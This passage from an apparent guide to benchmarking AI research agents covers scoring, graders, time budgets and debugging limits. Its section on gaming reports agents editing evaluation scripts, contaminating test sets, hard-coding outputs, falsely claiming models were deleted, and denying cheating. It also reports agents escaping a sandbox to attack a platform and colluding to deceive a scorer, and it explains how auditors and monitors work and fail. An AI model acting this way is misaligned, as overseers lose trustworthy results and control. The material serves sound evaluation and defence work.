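| Conclusion | 21.0 | 13.4 |
| Implementation and execution together | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All four correct | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Number of tasks with an execution check | 420 | 235 |

o3-mini scored between 15 and 21 percent on the individual parts but got everything right on only two of 420 tasks (0.5 percent). The part scores alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking it could do about a fifth of the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got everything right on one of 235 tasks (0.4 percent), too small a difference to rank one agent above the other on this measure.

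Single scores are too generous. A program may run without an error even if it does the wrong experiment or uses made-up data. An agent can also write a plausible conclusion without having done the experiment, and Kon and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands often did something like this. Conclusions can be easy to guess, because when a published paper asks whether its new method beats an old one, the answer is usually yes. A joint score gives no credit for a correct conclusion if the experiment's design was wrong.

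Kon and colleagues also added the requirements in stages on the tasks where they had run the code. The average score across agents was 20.6 percent with only a check for forbidden behaviour. It fell to 3.7 percent when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4 percent when the implementation was added, and to 0.2 percent when execution was added.

These agents date from early 2025 and had at most 40 minutes per task, so current agents would probably score much higher. Their scores would still drop a lot under joint scoring, as agents' scores do under FrontierChallenge's rule that every file must be right. Grading mistakes also lower joint scores. A grader that wrongly rejects one correct part in ten, independently of the others, will fail about a third of the experiments whose four parts are all correct. The separate scores are still useful for finding where an agent fails.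 In EXP-Bench, the most common fault was code that lacked an essential component (39.7 percent), followed by missing or wrongly configured software (29.4 percent).

### Graders that run code and graders that are language models

EXP-Bench uses both kinds of grader. First, a language model called the monitor reads the log of the run and checks for three violations: opening the original paper, using version control to look at other versions of the code (which could still contain the scripts the team removed), and using fake, hard-coded or placeholder data instead of running the experiment. If the monitor finds a violation, it also looks in the log for a cause, such as a crash or a refusal by the model. The team discards runs with violations before the execution check.

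A language model then compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with the correct ones. Finally, a program runs the agent's code in a clean copy of the environment. This catches code that worked only because of something left over in the agent's environment, such as a package it installed by hand and did not list. This check is slow, so Kon and colleagues applied it to only some runs.

A grader that runs code applies the same checks to every submission, however well its explanation is written, but it checks only what the tester thought of. If the expected output is a table of accuracies, a program that prints an invented table may pass. A language model can detect that no experiment produced the table, and it can assess whether a conclusion follows from the results. However, its scores may vary between readings of the same work, and they may be too high for confident prose. In EXP-Bench,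 the judge was o3-mini, which was also the backbone of the best agent. A model may give higher scores to work that resembles its own, so a judge from another model family would have been safer.

Small grading errors matter most when success is rare. If 2 percent of runs are correct, and a model judge accepts all of these but also 5 percent of the incorrect ones, the measured success rate will be 6.9 percent, and only 29 percent of the accepted runs will be correct. Adding an execution check that passes every correct run and 15 percent of the wrongly accepted ones lowers the measured rate to 2.7 percent and raises the share of accepted runs that are correct to 73 percent. This is a good reason to use both kinds of grader even if neither is very accurate.

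When most runs fail, overall agreement between a judge and human graders is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. If 98 percent of runs are failures, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 98 percent of the time. A tester should have people grade a sample and report separately how many correct runs the judge rejected and how many incorrect ones it accepted.

### How agents game their scores

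Before building AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot to find out how common evaluation gaming (raising a score without doing the intended work) is on real scientific code. They took 12 tasks from five benchmarks presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the paper, the original code, the task and the data just as the researchers had released them. The agent had to improve the reported metric. It gamed 5 of the 12 tasks severely, in four ways:

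- It reported results selectively, by testing on a favourable part of the test set and presenting that score as the main result.
- It contaminated the test set. For example, it looked at which test cases the model got wrong, or used test data to choose a model or its settings.
- It manipulated the metric, by inventing its own evaluation procedure, declaring the official metric incorrect or editing the evaluation script in its model's favour.
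- It hard-coded the outputs or copied predictions from earlier runs. Zhong and colleagues also include here false claims that good models had been deleted by accident, which covered up failures.

Some of this looks like deliberate deception, but an agent can game a score without intending to deceive. Many of the original repositories had no clear definition of the metric, no fixed division of the data or no complete evaluation script. An agent may then mistake test data for ordinary data, as it might with the leaked labels in MLE-bench. People make the same mistake. In one of the 20 benchmarks, which forecasts how much carbon forests store, the original researchers had used the test set to choose which version of their model to report. When Zhong and colleagues chose it with separate validation data, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, partly because the model had a tenth less data to train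 on.

### Separating improvement, testing and auditing

After the pilot, Zhong and colleagues concluded that they could not give an agent a raw repository and trust the score it reported. They first prepared each task much as the ResearchGym team had, by running the published model until its score matched the paper's within a tolerance or they could explain the difference. They fixed the training, validation and test splits and wrote missing scripts. Two people then independently checked every task.

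The preparation also split the evaluation code into two scripts. The agent can run the first any number of times to measure a model on validation data. The second measures the final model on test data and exists only in a separate container, which shares no files with the agent's container during the run. The agent therefore can't change the final score by editing its own copy of the evaluation script.

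Each run has three stages:

1. The improving agent gets the paper, the working code and the training and validation data. It changes the code, trains models and saves the best one.
2. A separate evaluation agent loads that model and measures it on the test data with the standard script.
3. An auditing agent reads the logs of the first two stages and compares them with the code and the official repository. It looks for gaming, including attempts that the agent later undid, and returns a verdict of clean or compromised.

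The model in the second stage only runs the script, so code still computes the score. The test data are used only once, so the agent can't choose among its models by test score. The test is fair only if the validation data resemble the test data, and the team selected benchmarks where they do.

In the main experiment, each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs per run. The average gains were 10.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4 percent for Codex with GPT-5.4. On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published model. The best gain on each benchmark ranged from 1.1 percent, in predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, to 64.4 percent, in predicting how power flows through an electrical grid. The auditors flagged none of the runs.

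One of the two largest gains came in a benchmark on images of Mars, where Opus replaced an object detector with one better suited to finding small cones, and precision on that task rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The other came on the power grid task, where Opus added a squared form of the evaluation metric to the loss function and changed some training settings. Training directly on the metric is legitimate here because it measures how badly a prediction violates the balance of power in the grid, and engineers want that violation to be small. When a metric captures the goal only loosely, training on it can raise the score without producing a better model.

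Most of the other gains came from standard engineering, such as larger networks and different learning-rate schedules, although Opus gained much less when it could change only the hyperparameters. A clean audit shows that a gain is legitimate, but the gain may still involve no new scientific idea.

### How far to trust an auditor that is a language model

Zhong and colleagues tested their auditors in three ways. Their usual auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, might be biased toward agents from its own model family, so they had Opus, Codex and Gemini each audit the same 40 runs, half of the total. All 120 verdicts were clean. They also gave the three auditors five pilot runs with known gaming, and all three caught every case. People then read 15 audit reports from the main experiment and agreed with all of them.

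This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. An auditor that catches only 55 percent of gaming would catch five cases out of five about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a detection rate that low. Using three auditors adds less than it seems to, because all three saw the same five cases. The 15 clean reports are similarly limited, because even if people had found gaming in 18 percent of all the runs, a random sample of 15 would contain none about one time in twenty.

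The five cases were also fairly easy. The team derived its four kinds of gaming from the pilot, and the auditors' instructions list closely matching patterns to look for, so the auditors showed that they can find what their instructions describe. Zhong and colleagues say they can't rule out subtler behaviour, such as an agent interpreting the task in a way that happens to suit it.

Another weakness is that the improving agent is told to copy its own session log into the folder the auditor will read, so it could in principle leave something out. It would be safer for the harness to record the log where the agent can't write.

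Asking the agent whether it cheated cannot replace an audit. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A more thorough audit can change a benchmark's results considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. The rate of honest solutions is the pass rate times the share of honest passes:

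0.415 × (1 − 0.371) = 0.261, or 26.1 percent

Two earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found much less cheating: 0.3 percent of logs in one and 3.4 percent of successful runs in the other. A tester therefore can't assume that a low rate from one audit holds for another set of runs. Because the earlier audits covered different runs, the gap doesn't show how much cheating those auditors missed.

A benchmark can avoid relying on an auditor's judgment by planting opportunities to cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that people and model judges can both be unreliable at detecting gaming, and so builds known shortcuts into the benchmark's tasks that a program can automatically detect an agent taking. This accurately measures the use of those shortcuts, but misses any others an agent might find. Planted shortcuts would also help to test auditors, because a tester could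 create hundreds of known cases instead of five.

### How often current models cheat

The most recent comparison across models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows 9 of the 20 models. Some of the figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

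| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest and lowest rates are too far apart for chance to explain, but small gaps mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

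The scenarios are ordinary tasks, not scientific experiments, and Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was still using. A research agent might never face that choice, but it has many chances to misuse test data. The rates are therefore a reason to audit some models more closely than others, but a tester can't use them to work out how many passes on a particular benchmark are honest.

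The opportunities to cheat that a task offers probably matter as much as the model. In AGENT4SCI, the agent gamed 5 of 12 tasks in the raw repositories, but after the team separated the test data and closed the loopholes, the auditors flagged none of the 80 runs. The instructions in the main experiment also forbade cheating, so these changes may not be the only reason. Instructions alone don't reliably prevent cheating, though. In the study by Kouremetis, the strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings than with no warning.

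### What has to lie outside the agent's reach

The safest approach is to prevent the agent from gaming the score where possible and audit for the rest. The grader and the test answers should be on a system the agent can't read or change. The agent should submit its code or trained model, and the grader should compute the score from that. If the agent reports its own score instead, the tester has to trust that the agent measured it correctly.

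Old logs and outputs need the same protection, because they may contain answers. One way agents cheated in the AGENT4SCI pilot was by copying predictions from earlier runs. In EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues give each agent a fresh copy of the repository with the relevant scripts removed, but they still need the monitor to catch agents that look through other versions of the code. Deleting the version history would prevent this, so the monitor would no longer have to check for it.

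Agents can also learn to cheat from logs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose earlier record had also been empty. Testers should therefore remove any cheat they catch from everything later agents can see, and start each run with an agent that has no memory of earlier runs.

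The agent should also be unable to change or disable its time and spending limits. If the program that enforces the deadline runs inside the agent's container, the agent can stop it, perhaps by accident while clearing old processes. Zhong and colleagues had a person stop each run at 12 hours and collect the files.

Testers also need to check that the barriers hold, because a capable agent may get past a weak one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

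## Setting limits on time and compute

A time limit determines how many experiments an agent can run, and therefore which strategies can raise its score. In the classifier example, one training run takes 50 minutes, so an agent with two hours can complete two. It trains once with each loss function and reports that the new one does not help. With more time, it also tries a lower learning rate and may reach the opposite conclusion.

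An agent with eight hours can complete nine training runs. That is enough to train with each loss function at two learning rates, running each combination twice, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A careful agent would do this, while a careless one would submit after its first good result. With a two-hour limit, both might submit identical work.

Short limits are useful for testing whether agents ration their training time. An agent with two hours could train a dozen versions for five minutes each on a tenth of the photographs, compare them roughly, and save its one full training run for the best. The limit has to be tight enough to make this worthwhile for the agent.

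### Kinds of budget

Time is only one of the things a tester can limit, and each kind of limit favours different agents.

| Budget | What it limits | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time from the start of the run to the submission | Those that respond quickly and run experiments side by side |
| Processor hours | Time on GPUs or ordinary processors | Those that think for a long time before each experiment |
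| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Those that reason briefly, keep long logs out of the prompt and run few, long experiments |
| Money | The bill for model calls, and sometimes for computing | Those with cheap models |
| Steps | Actions, or submissions to a grader | Those that do a lot of work in each action |

A limit in dollars is close to what a user cares about, but the amount of work it allows changes with prices. If a provider halves its price, the same agent can do twice as much work, and its score may rise. Step limits don't account for how much work each step involves. A script that trains the classifier at ten learning rates counts as one step, while an agent that opens ten files to check its work uses ten.

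Some testers set many limits at once. In *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for formulas that predict cryptocurrency returns. A run stopped when it reached any of seven limits: $10 of model use, 1,000 submissions, 16 processor core-hours, 10 million output tokens, 10,000 model responses, 100 gibibytes written to disk, or 48 hours of active time. The dollar limit is an equivalent cost, so it also covers a model the team ran on its own hardware.

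Setting several limits keeps an agent from gaining much by shifting work from one resource to another, but it makes the scores harder to interpret because agents may stop for different reasons. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave each run $10 for model calls. When the task was matching pictures with captions, the main sub-task cost $9.66 on average, which left almost no money for the other sub-tasks, however many hours remained. The main sub-task in reinforcement learning cost only $1.62.

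### What counts against the clock

An eight-hour limit is ambiguous unless the tester says whether it includes the model's response time. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps and waits for each response before doing anything else. If the model takes 20 seconds per response, the agent waits 100 minutes in total and has time for seven training runs. At 90 seconds per response, it waits seven and a half hours and has no time for any. If the limit counts only the training runs, the agent can complete nine at either speed. Response times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so the same agent may complete fewer runs on one day than on another.

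*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives agents six hours to reproduce the results of an astrophysics paper, including the time spent running code and waiting for model responses. It uses papers whose core results take less than six hours to compute on a four-core workstation with one GPU. An agent working on a paper close to that maximum would have almost no time to think and no time to run anything twice.

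*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), which tests prediction from tabular data, measures time from the start of the run until the agent finishes, excluding the time taken to check and score the submission. This rule is sensible, but with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, a slow model may spend much of its time generating responses.

Testers also treat the deadline differently. Under Pinchuk's rule, a run that exceeds the limit by more than a small margin counts as a timeout and gets no credit, even if a submission file exists. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 to 120 minutes for each of seven machine-learning tasks. When time runs out, its harness finds and scores the best model the agent has saved.

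*MLE-bench* asks developers to report their hardware and running time. A complete report would also state whether the time limit includes response time, software installation and waiting for a free GPU, what happens at the deadline, and whether the agent can see how much time it has left.

### The range of limits in use

Current limits range from minutes to days.

| Test | What the agent does | Time limit |
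|---|---|---|
| TML-bench | Predicts outcomes from tables of data | 4, 10 or 20 minutes |
| 1GC-7RC | Trains models on one GPU, mostly from scratch | 40 to 120 minutes |
| FrontierCS 2 | Replaces code deleted from a published program | 5 hours |
| ReplicationBench | Reproduces results from astrophysics papers | 6 hours |
| ResearchGym | Devises a new method for a published problem | 12 hours |
| MLE-bench | Enters past data-science competitions | 24 hours |
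| EverMine | Searches for formulas that predict returns | 48 hours |

TasteVal allows even more, up to 120 hours of elapsed time. This range is partly due to the tasks, since a model for a small table may train in seconds and an image classifier may need an hour.

Cost also helps explain these limits. Attempting all 75 MLE-bench competitions once takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours in total. The whole study by Kampa and colleagues, with seven agents and five runs per task, could use at most 245 GPU-hours. Pinchuk puts the cost of running the full TML-bench suite at about $10. For a tester with a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer tasks or, as in DeltaML-Bench, fewer repetitions.

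### Early experiments with more resources

In 2024, *MLE-bench* varied time, hardware and the number of attempts separately. Its standard setup gave an agent 24 hours and one A10, a fairly modest GPU. In this setup, GPT-4o with the AIDE harness earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts.

With 100 hours, GPT-4o earned medals in 11.8 percent of competitions. It won many of these in the first couple of hours and then added to them slowly. The team graded AIDE's chosen solution every hour, and the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE doesn't always pick its best solution. The team also raised AIDE's limit on candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000, so some of the gain may come from the higher limit rather than the extra time.

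Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o earned medals in 9.1 percent of attempts without a GPU, 8.7 percent with one and 10.2 percent with two, with standard errors between 0.5 and 2 points. The team read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second, so the result is weak evidence of how much a second GPU would help an agent that used it. GPT-4o did as well without a GPU, which suggests that it won most of its medals with small models that don't need one.

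Making more attempts helped much more than extending a single run. With one run per competition, o1-preview won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions. With eight, at least one run won a medal in 34.1 percent. GPT-4o reached 17.0 percent with six runs. Those six runs take up to 144 hours in total, somewhat more than one 100-hour run, but they won medals in many more competitions. The comparison favours repeated attempts, though, because it counts the best of the six after the grader has scored them all. Someone who had to choose one submission without seeing the hidden scores would do worse.

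*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven AI research tasks under matched time limits. The agents did better than the experts under short limits but worse under long ones. A tester who used only one limit could have concluded that either group was better, depending on the limit. These agents are long out of date, but the time limit can also change how any two agents rank if one starts quickly and the other keeps improving.

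### What later tests found

More time generally helped in TML-bench, but not reliably. Pinchuk ran ten models on four Kaggle competitions with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, and took the median of five successful runs at each limit. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median never got worse as the limit rose. If chance alone ordered the three medians, this would happen in only about seven of the 40.

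The gains could be small. In a competition on forecasting visitor numbers in shopping streets, the best model's error fell from 0.0668 to 0.0658 and then to 0.0655. Pinchuk changed the instructions along with the limit, and the 20-minute instructions focused on XGBoost, a standard method for this kind of data, so some of the improvement may come from that advice. But the medians leave out failed runs, so they don't show any benefit from fewer timeouts.

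The study also reports that average performance rises with the time limit, but this is weaker evidence that more time helps. For each competition and time limit, the scoring gives the best model 1 and the worst 0. These scores measure each model only relative to the others, so the average can rise even if every model gets worse. To learn whether time helps, a tester has to compare scores on a scale that stays the same at every limit.

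In ResearchGym, scores typically stopped rising after about 9 of the 12 hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries, and the results didn't improve. However, the best runs probably had the least room to improve, so this experiment can't show whether a poor run would have caught up.

Nine hours may also be too short for some tasks, and a lower limit would be riskier. The benchmark's only success in the main experiment came on the time-series task, where the agent took 252 minutes on average to make its first attempt at the main sub-task. With a four-hour limit, a typical run would have ended with nothing to grade. In reinforcement learning, the first attempt came after only 14 minutes.

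More computing power did not raise average review scores in a study of agents that write whole computer-science papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Codex with GPT-5.4 write three papers on each of eight topics, first with one A6000 GPU and then with the much faster H100. The paper is inconsistent about the number of H100s, giving one in its setup and eight in its results. AI reviewers with access to the code gave the A6000 papers an average of 4.50 out of 10 and the H100 papers 4.26. With the H100, scores rose in three topics, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

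The team concludes that the bottleneck is the agent's experiment design, not computing power. This is plausible for Codex, which planned fewer than six experiments per paper and often described its work as a pilot study, so it had few ways to use a faster machine. But the result comes from one agent, and another that planned larger experiments might well have benefited from more computing power.

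When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent a tool for running several experiments at once, its average score, as a share of the published result, was 0.13, compared with 0.39 in the ordinary runs. In one case, the agent started three training jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The team tried the tool in only a small number of runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a tester who provides eight GPUs should check that the agent can keep track of eight jobs.

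Budgets still matter. In AutoDataBench, where the agent has to learn by trial and error, its score nearly tripled when it had four times as much time.

### Agents that stop early

A limit has no direct effect on an agent that finishes long before it. In the *MLE-bench* experiments, two general-purpose harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the agents were instructed to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE repeatedly prompts the model for improvements until it reaches the limit. With GPT-4o in all three, AIDE earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4 percent and MLAB in 0.8 percent. AIDE's longer runs probably explain some of the gap, but it was also the only one of the three designed for Kaggle competitions.

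The agents in ReplicationBench stopped even earlier. The limit was six hours, but the median running time was between 2 and 40 minutes, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked longest and had the highest score, 22 percent, while OpenAI's o4-mini worked for the shortest time and had the lowest, 14 percent. Experts who read the transcripts found that agents often gave up because they wrongly believed that a task was impossible or needed too much computing. Ye and colleagues attribute part of the difference in scores between models to persistence. But a more capable agent may also work longer because it gets further into a task and finds more to do.

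An agent that stops early isn't always weaker. In 1GC-7RC, Codex with GPT-5.5 used half of its allotted time on average, while the other six agents typically used all of theirs. The table shows average scores over up to five runs. For language modelling and time series, lower scores are better.

| Task | Time Codex used | Starting script | Codex | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular prediction | 44% | 0.806 | 0.972 | 0.970 |
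| Text classification | 59% | 0.793 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| Graph learning | 51% | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| Language modelling | 62% | 3.438 | 2.096 | 2.086 |
| Image classification | 63% | 0.343 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| Time series | 38% | 0.384 | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| Image segmentation | 34% | 0.660 | 0.786 | 0.832 |

Codex had the best average on three of the seven tasks. It often trained two to four small models in parallel during the first half of its time, combined their predictions and submitted the result. Kampa and colleagues suspect that it stopped there to save tokens. Stopping early may have hurt its result on image segmentation (labelling every pixel of a picture), where it used only 27 of its 80 minutes and finished well behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also stopped early on the time-series task, but the agents that kept going on that task gained very little.

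The number of experiments an agent runs predicts quality no better than the time it spends. Qwen 3.6 Plus launched about 13 training scripts per run and had the lowest overall score of the seven agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 launched about eight and had the highest. Many of Qwen's scripts tried different settings of the same design. Opus compared several designs and dropped the weak ones early.

Agents that write whole papers may also leave much of their budget unused, so testers need a policy for agents that stop early. One option is to accept the agent's decision to stop, which measures what a user would get by assigning the task and walking away. Another is to have the harness tell the agent how much time remains and ask it to continue, which comes closer to measuring what the agent can do. Both are reasonable, but every agent in a comparison should get the same treatment. If the harness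 prompts only one of them to continue, that agent may score higher just because it worked longer.

### Where a plateau comes from

Suppose the classifier agent reaches 91.6 percent after three hours and has not improved on that after twelve. It may be unable to find a better approach, but the harness or the task could also be limiting its score.

The task is the easiest of these to check. If the best published solution reaches 91.7 percent, there is little left to gain, and more time will not separate good agents from average ones. For example, in the time-series task in 1GC-7RC, the starting script has an error of 0.384, the best average among the agents is 0.376, and a strong published method reaches 0.375. In image segmentation, by contrast, other agents scored well above Codex with the same files and limit, so the task did not limit Codex's score.

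A harness can cause a plateau by capping the number of attempts, as AIDE does, or by handling a long history badly. Garikaparthi and colleagues link their nine-hour plateau to the agent's growing record of past steps. As a run goes on, the agent makes more faulty requests, and the summaries meant to shorten the record lose important details. A tester can check for this by starting a new run from the best saved code, with a one-page note on what the agent has already tried. If the score starts rising again, the old history was probably the problem. On MLE-bench, six separate runs beat one long run, which also suggests that starting afresh can work better than continuing, although the counting rule explains part of that advantage.

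If neither a fresh start nor a different harness helps, and other models do better on the same task, the underlying model is likely what limits the agent. More hours would probably not have helped the ResearchGym agents that kept proposing the same recipe for continual learning.

A flat curve can also mean that nothing is running. In one ResearchGym run, a training job crashed and its log file stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file six times. It noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, decided that the output was probably buffered, and kept waiting. On a graph of score against time, those hours look the same as a plateau. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a record of when each experiment started and finished.

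### Choosing and reporting a limit

These results suggest a procedure for setting a limit. It takes some extra compute at the start, but it can prevent a whole benchmark from measuring the wrong thing.

1. **Time one complete experiment.** Run the starting code or the reference solution on the hardware the agents will use. Then count the experiments a careful person would need. For the classifier, this is eight training runs of 50 minutes, so any limit below 6 hours and 40 minutes rules out the careful approach.

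2. **Run a pilot with a generous limit.** Use a few tasks that won't appear in the final test, at least two different agents, and perhaps twice the time that seems necessary. The harness should save the agent's current choice at regular intervals, as the MLE-bench team did every hour. Grade these copies only after the run, so that the agent can't learn from the scores.

3. **Draw the curve of score against budget.** Plot both the version the agent would have submitted at each point and the best version it had produced by then. If the gap between them grows, the agent is finding good solutions and failing to choose them, and more time won't solve that.

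4. **Repeat a few runs with the shorter limits.** An agent that knows it has 24 hours may spend the first two reading and planning. Its score after two hours is then lower than it would be with a two-hour limit. Keep the instructions the same apart from the stated time, or the curve will mix the effects of both.

5. **Choose a limit beyond the steep part of the curve.** On the steep part, a slow server or one failed experiment can change the ranking. If the curves of two agents cross, use a limit on each side of the crossing and report both results.

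6. **Record what each run used and why it ended.** The record should cover time, processor hours, tokens, money and steps, including those without a limit. Pinchuk's logs did not record tokens, so the study can't compare how efficiently the models used them.

For five runs of the classifier agent, the report might look like this, with invented figures:

| Resource | Allowed | Used: median (range) | Runs that hit the limit |
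|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including model responses | 12 hours | 9.4 hours (3.1 to 12) | 2 |
| Model calls | $20 | $11 ($4 to $20) | 1 |
| GPU time | No separate limit | 6.7 hours (1.7 to 10) | None |

The other two runs ended because the agent chose to submit. In one of them, the agent stopped after 3.1 hours and two training runs, so a longer limit would not have helped, though a prompt to continue might have. The run that spent all of its $20 might have done better with a cheaper model or shorter prompts. Only the two runs that reached 12 hours could clearly have used more time.

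## Deciding how many debugging attempts and how much harness to allow

Many harnesses limit how many times an agent may correct code that has failed. Suppose the classifier agent runs its new loss function and the program stops because a package is missing. The agent installs a version of the package that conflicts with the training script. It installs another version, and now the labels have the wrong format. It converts the labels, and the GPU runs out of memory. If the harness allows three debugging attempts, the experiment ends there. The tester records a failure without learning anything about the loss function, even though a fourth correction might have taken only a minute.

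A cap does have a purpose. Without one, an agent can spend its whole budget repairing an idea that it should have dropped.

### The debugging loop

After a crash, the agent sees only what the harness passes on. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a study by researchers at EPFL and Apple, one harness sends the model the reason for the failure, a shortened copy of the output and error messages, and a summary of the hardware the program used. It also reports whether the program crashed by itself or the system stopped it for using too much memory. Without this information, an agent might rewrite correct code that just needed more memory than the machine had. The model replies with a corrected version of the whole script, and the loop continues until the script produces a valid submission or six hours have passed.

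Testers count debugging attempts in different ways. *SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) allows three debugging steps within a search of ten steps. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) sets no separate cap on debugging, but it limits the agent to 50 actions in total, so repairs leave fewer actions for other work. FML-bench (Zou and colleagues) counts one step each time the agent runs the validation command. Thinking and editing don't use up steps, but a crashed run counts the same as a finished experiment. Depending on the agent, between 11 and 27 percent of steps produced no valid result because of errors, timeouts or violations of the task rules.

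### Running code is not correct code

Zhang and Sun used ScienceAgentBench to measure the effect of debugging. The benchmark checks the output of the agent's program with a script written for each task. The table shows their results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models would score much higher, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods.

| Method | Debugging attempts | Execution rate | Success rate | Model cost per task |
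|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | None | 42.2% | 7.5% | $0.01 |
| Self-Debug | Up to 10 | 71.2% | 14.7% | $0.06 |
| SciNav | Up to 3 | 66.0% | 16.1% | $0.51 |

Ten debugging attempts raised the execution rate by 29 points but the success rate by only 7.2, or about one more correct program for every four more that ran. SciNav starts from five different solutions, has a model compare them in pairs, and develops the best two. Fewer of its programs ran than Self-Debug's, but slightly more were correct. Its lead of 1.4 points amounts to one or two tasks on a benchmark of about a hundred, but SciNav also had the higher success rate with a later GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Self-Debug had the higher execution rate (84.3 percent against 72.5) but the lower success rate (22.5 percent against 25.5).

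Zhang and Sun also examined 20 tasks that SciNav failed, though the percentages they report are consistent with 19 tasks, not 20. In 68.4 percent of the tasks, the agent wrote programs that ran, but none was correct. In 15.8 percent, no program ran, and in another 15.8 percent, the agent found a correct solution but submitted a different one. More debugging attempts would have directly helped only with the tasks where no program ran.

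A mistake that doesn't stop the program produces no error message. The classifier agent could get rid of its label error by deleting every photograph that triggers it. The script would then finish and print an accuracy, raising the execution rate, but the result would be worthless. Agents therefore need attempts for improving programs that already run. When Zhang and Sun allowed SciNav to do this, its success rate rose from 45.2 to 57.1 percent on tasks that at least one agent had solved before.

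### How much debugging is worth

Kim and colleagues built AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which the tester can adjust how much code the agent has to write. They took the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and deleted one to five functions at a time from a pool of 85. The agent gets the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passes if every result is within 5 percent of the original code's result.

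With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5 percent of tasks and GPT-4o passed 35.3 percent. With two missing, they passed 9.6 and 8.5 percent, and with five, most models passed almost none. As with joint scores, much of the drop comes from having to get every function right. An agent with an independent 36.5 percent chance on each function would get two right 13 percent of the time.

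The team then compared a fixed pipeline with agents that choose their own actions. The pipeline finds the relevant text and code, fills in the missing function and runs the experiment, with no chance to debug. GPT-4o passed 8.3 percent of tasks in the pipeline and 35.3 percent when it could choose its actions. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 27.8 percent in the pipeline and 33.3 percent when it could choose. Reasoning seems to have replaced some but not all of the debugging.

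Debugging probably accounts for much of the difference, because the free agents' first attempt crashed in 69.4 percent of runs. In 29.1 percent of runs the agent got the code working after a crash, and in 18.6 percent the repaired code was also correct. About two thirds of the repaired programs were correct, a much higher share than on ScienceAgentBench. One likely reason is that these agents were filling a gap in an otherwise sound program. The comparison doesn't completely isolate debugging, because the free agents could also look up whatever they needed in the paper and the code.

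### A coding session instead of a chat

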